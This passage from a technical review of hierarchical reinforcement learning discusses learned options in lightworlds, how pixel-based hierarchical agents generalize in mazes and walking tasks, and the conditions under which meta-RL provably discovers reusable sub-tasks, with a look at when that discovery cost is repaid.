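The options themselves come from recordings of solved tasks. The method searches for the set of options that would have made the recorded actions most probable if an agent with those options had produced them. Vereecken and colleagues compared the outcome description with Konidaris and Barto's light sensors, using this method to learn four options from each. They used 100 random lightworlds with two to five rooms:

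- With two rooms, neither set of options improved on learning without options.
- The benefit grew with the number of rooms, and the outcome-based options did better than the sensor-based ones.
- With five rooms, only the agent with outcome-based options earned a positive average return.

The automatic construction beat features that an expert had designed for this domain, but it did not learn the description. A person chose the outcomes to predict, and an oracle (a part of the program with perfect knowledge of the future) supplied the predictions. A real agent would have to learn to make these predictions, and its errors could cancel some of the advantage.

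### Learned skills in new places

A system that learns from images has to find shared features itself. Cristea-Platon, Mazoure and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Pixel-Based Hierarchical Policies for Task Generalization*, compared Director, a hierarchical agent, with DreamerV3, a flat one. Both learn a model of the environment from images and train inside it. Director's high-level policy sets a goal in the model's internal representation every eight steps, and its low-level policy tries to reach that goal.

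In one experiment, simulated walkers had to match a target speed. Two-legged walkers trained at speeds from 1 to 3, and four-legged walkers at speeds from 0.5 to 1.5. After training, the hierarchical agent and the agent it was compared with performed about equally well at these speeds. The hierarchical agent did consistently better at speeds outside the training range, from standing still to running.

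In another, a four-legged robot learned to reach a green ball in a 5-by-5 box, with a reward for being close to it. Cristea-Platon and colleagues then moved the robot to a larger box and to L-shaped and S-shaped mazes, and replaced the reward with one that did not show how far away the ball was. The last three rows of the table show how much training each agent needed to solve the S-shaped maze:

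| Test | Flat agent | Hierarchical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Balls reached in the training box, per 3,000 steps | 12 | 29.5 |
| Balls reached in a 9-by-9 box, per 3,000 steps | 3 | 14 |
| Success in the L-shaped maze | 90% | 100% |
| Success in the S-shaped maze | 0% | 60% |
| Steps to learn the S-shaped maze from scratch | 1,560,000 | 1,920,000 |
| Steps when all parts of the trained agent keep learning | 660,000 | 960,000 |
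| Steps when only the high-level policy and the model keep learning | – | 220,000 |

In the first row, the hierarchical agent was already far ahead in the box where both agents had trained, even though only the reward had changed there. Cristea-Platon and colleagues suggest that the flat agent had relied on the reward signal, which both agents receive as an input, to find the ball. Part of the gap in the new mazes may therefore come from this reliance rather than from difficulty with new layouts. But the hierarchical agent's lead grew from about 2.5 times as many balls in the original box to nearly five times as many in the larger one, so layout probably mattered too.

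It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from long-lasting goals. In the walking tests, Cristea-Platon and colleagues varied how long the high-level policy kept each goal. Eight steps worked best, but the hierarchical agent generally beat the flat one at the other intervals too. One of these was two steps, the closest match to the flat agent, which performed each action twice. Other differences between the two published systems probably contributed to the advantage.

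The last three rows show more clearly when a hierarchy speeds up adaptation. When every part kept learning, the hierarchical agent adapted more slowly than the flat one. It adapted three times as fast as the flat agent only when the researchers froze the low-level policy, which they had already trained to walk. A robot in a maze with slippery floors might have to relearn walking, which would reduce this speedup.

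Wayfarer's options carried over to new rooms within a single game. Its skill network can respond to any image, whereas a table-based option has no values for states the agent has never visited. Lintunen and Machado took two options from 0.4% of the way through training on Montezuma's Revenge, when the agent had seen only the first room, and ran them in other rooms without further learning. One moved right and climbed down ladders in the next room, as it had in the first. The other moved left along ropes, and in a later room also used a pole that resembled a rope. Both avoided the deadly skulls.

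Lintunen and Machado call their evidence about what the options do "anecdotal". They selected the two options, and did not report how often each succeeded in unseen rooms or whether the other eight worked there. Ladders, ropes and skulls also look and behave much the same throughout the game. In Konidaris and colleagues' terms, the game supplies the shared features. The result shows that a network can learn such features from one room, but not that its skills would work in another game.

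### What the training tasks must reveal

*Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) gives conditions under which an agent is guaranteed to discover reusable sub-tasks by comparing several tasks. The tasks share the same states, which are divided into clusters such as rooms. Inside a cluster, every action has the same effect in all the tasks. An exit is an action in a particular state whose effect differs between tasks and which can lead to another cluster. The paper's example is a four-room grid with gates that are open in some tasks and closed in others. Once the agent knows the exits, each one defines an option that goes to the exit and stops there.

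The agent could find the exits by learning everything about every task and looking for differences. With T tasks, S states and A actions, the experience this needs grows in proportion to TS²A. Chua and colleagues' method concentrates on the places that matter for solving the tasks, and its leading term grows with TKS, where K is the number of exits. With 100 states, four actions and eight exits, that is 800T instead of 40,000T, about 50 times less, leaving out other terms and factors that depend on the tasks. It works if the training tasks meet three conditions:

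- When an exit's effect differs between two tasks, the difference is large enough to detect, by at least an amount β.
- Every exit matters in at least one task. If using it ended the episode without reward, the best achievable value would fall by more than α.
- As long as some exits remain undiscovered, there is a task in which the agent could do better, by more than ζ, if those exits worked as they do in the other tasks.

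The second condition ensures that the agent gathers data about each exit. Any policy within ε of the best value, where ε is smaller than α, must use the exit with a probability of more than

$$\frac{\alpha-\varepsilon}{H}$$

in an episode of H steps. With α = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and H = 20, that is more than 2% of episodes.

An agent that solves its tasks well goes only through open gates, because a closed gate is no use for reaching any goal. It therefore never sees that a gate open in one task is closed in another, so gates never meet the simpler requirement that every exit matter in two tasks where it behaves differently. Chua and colleagues instead have the agent imagine that a gate is open. Suppose it found a gate open in one task, and in another it takes a long way round. It recalculates its plan for the second task as if the gate were open there too. If the imagined plan is clearly better,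 the agent tries it, finds the gate closed and learns that the gate is an exit. To make such plans, it must also have explored one task thoroughly, including places that no good route passes through.

These conditions can fail in ordinary situations. If no training task sends the agent through a storeroom, the second condition fails for the storeroom's gate. If a gate is open in every training task, the agent treats passing through it as an ordinary move within one large room, and a later task that closes the gate violates the agent's assumptions. If opening a gate would never shorten a route in the tasks where it is closed, the agent won't be prompted to check it by imagining it open. The guarantee also requires actions inside a cluster to have the same effects in the new task, which rules out most changes in dynamics.

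When the conditions hold, the gain can be very large. The earlier regret bounds for single tasks took the hierarchy as given, whereas Chua and colleagues follow an agent that first discovers it. They construct a family of tasks in which a learner with the hierarchy has a regret of order √(H²N) after N episodes, and any learner without it does worse on at least one of them by a factor of order

$$2^{W/2}$$

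W is the largest number of steps needed to cross a cluster, so the factor is about 1,000 when W is 20. In these tasks, the agent must find the one leaf of a branching tree that gives slightly better odds than the others. Knowing the hierarchy means knowing which leaf that is, so the result is about the best case for transfer. In more general tasks, the bound includes a loss per episode that never shrinks, because the learned options may exclude the best policy. This loss disappears if movement inside the clusters is deterministic and the agent has learned the options perfectly.

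### Repaying the cost

Designing a hierarchy by hand takes expertise, and a designer has to choose new sub-tasks for each domain, such as taxis or kitchens, although further tasks in the same domain may need only a new sketch. An agent that learns its own sub-tasks needs extra experience and computation, which it can make up for only by reusing the sub-tasks. If discovery takes C extra steps and each later task saves D steps, the savings equal the extra steps after C/D later tasks.

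In the S-shaped maze, the hierarchical agent took 360,000 more steps than the flat one when learning from scratch, but 440,000 fewer when adapting from the box. These figures suggest that, if other mazes were similar, a single reuse would make up for the extra steps. But this comparison leaves out the extra computation and the effort of building a more complicated system, and it assumes that the new maze needs no new way of moving.

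The range of training tasks matters as much as their number. An agent trained on too little variety may learn skills that work only on those tasks, but variety can also make a discovery method fail if it has no features shared across tasks. Winder and colleagues found that HierGen produced no sub-tasks from recordings in which the colours and door positions differed.

Vereecken and colleagues do not count the training needed to learn the options, on the grounds that it is spread over more tasks each time the options are reused. Even without counting that training, the options brought no benefit in their two-room lightworlds. But options learned only in two-room worlds worked almost as well in worlds of three to five rooms as options learned in worlds of the same size as the test world. An agent may therefore be able to learn skills on small tasks, where practice takes less time, and make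 up for that training time on harder tasks.
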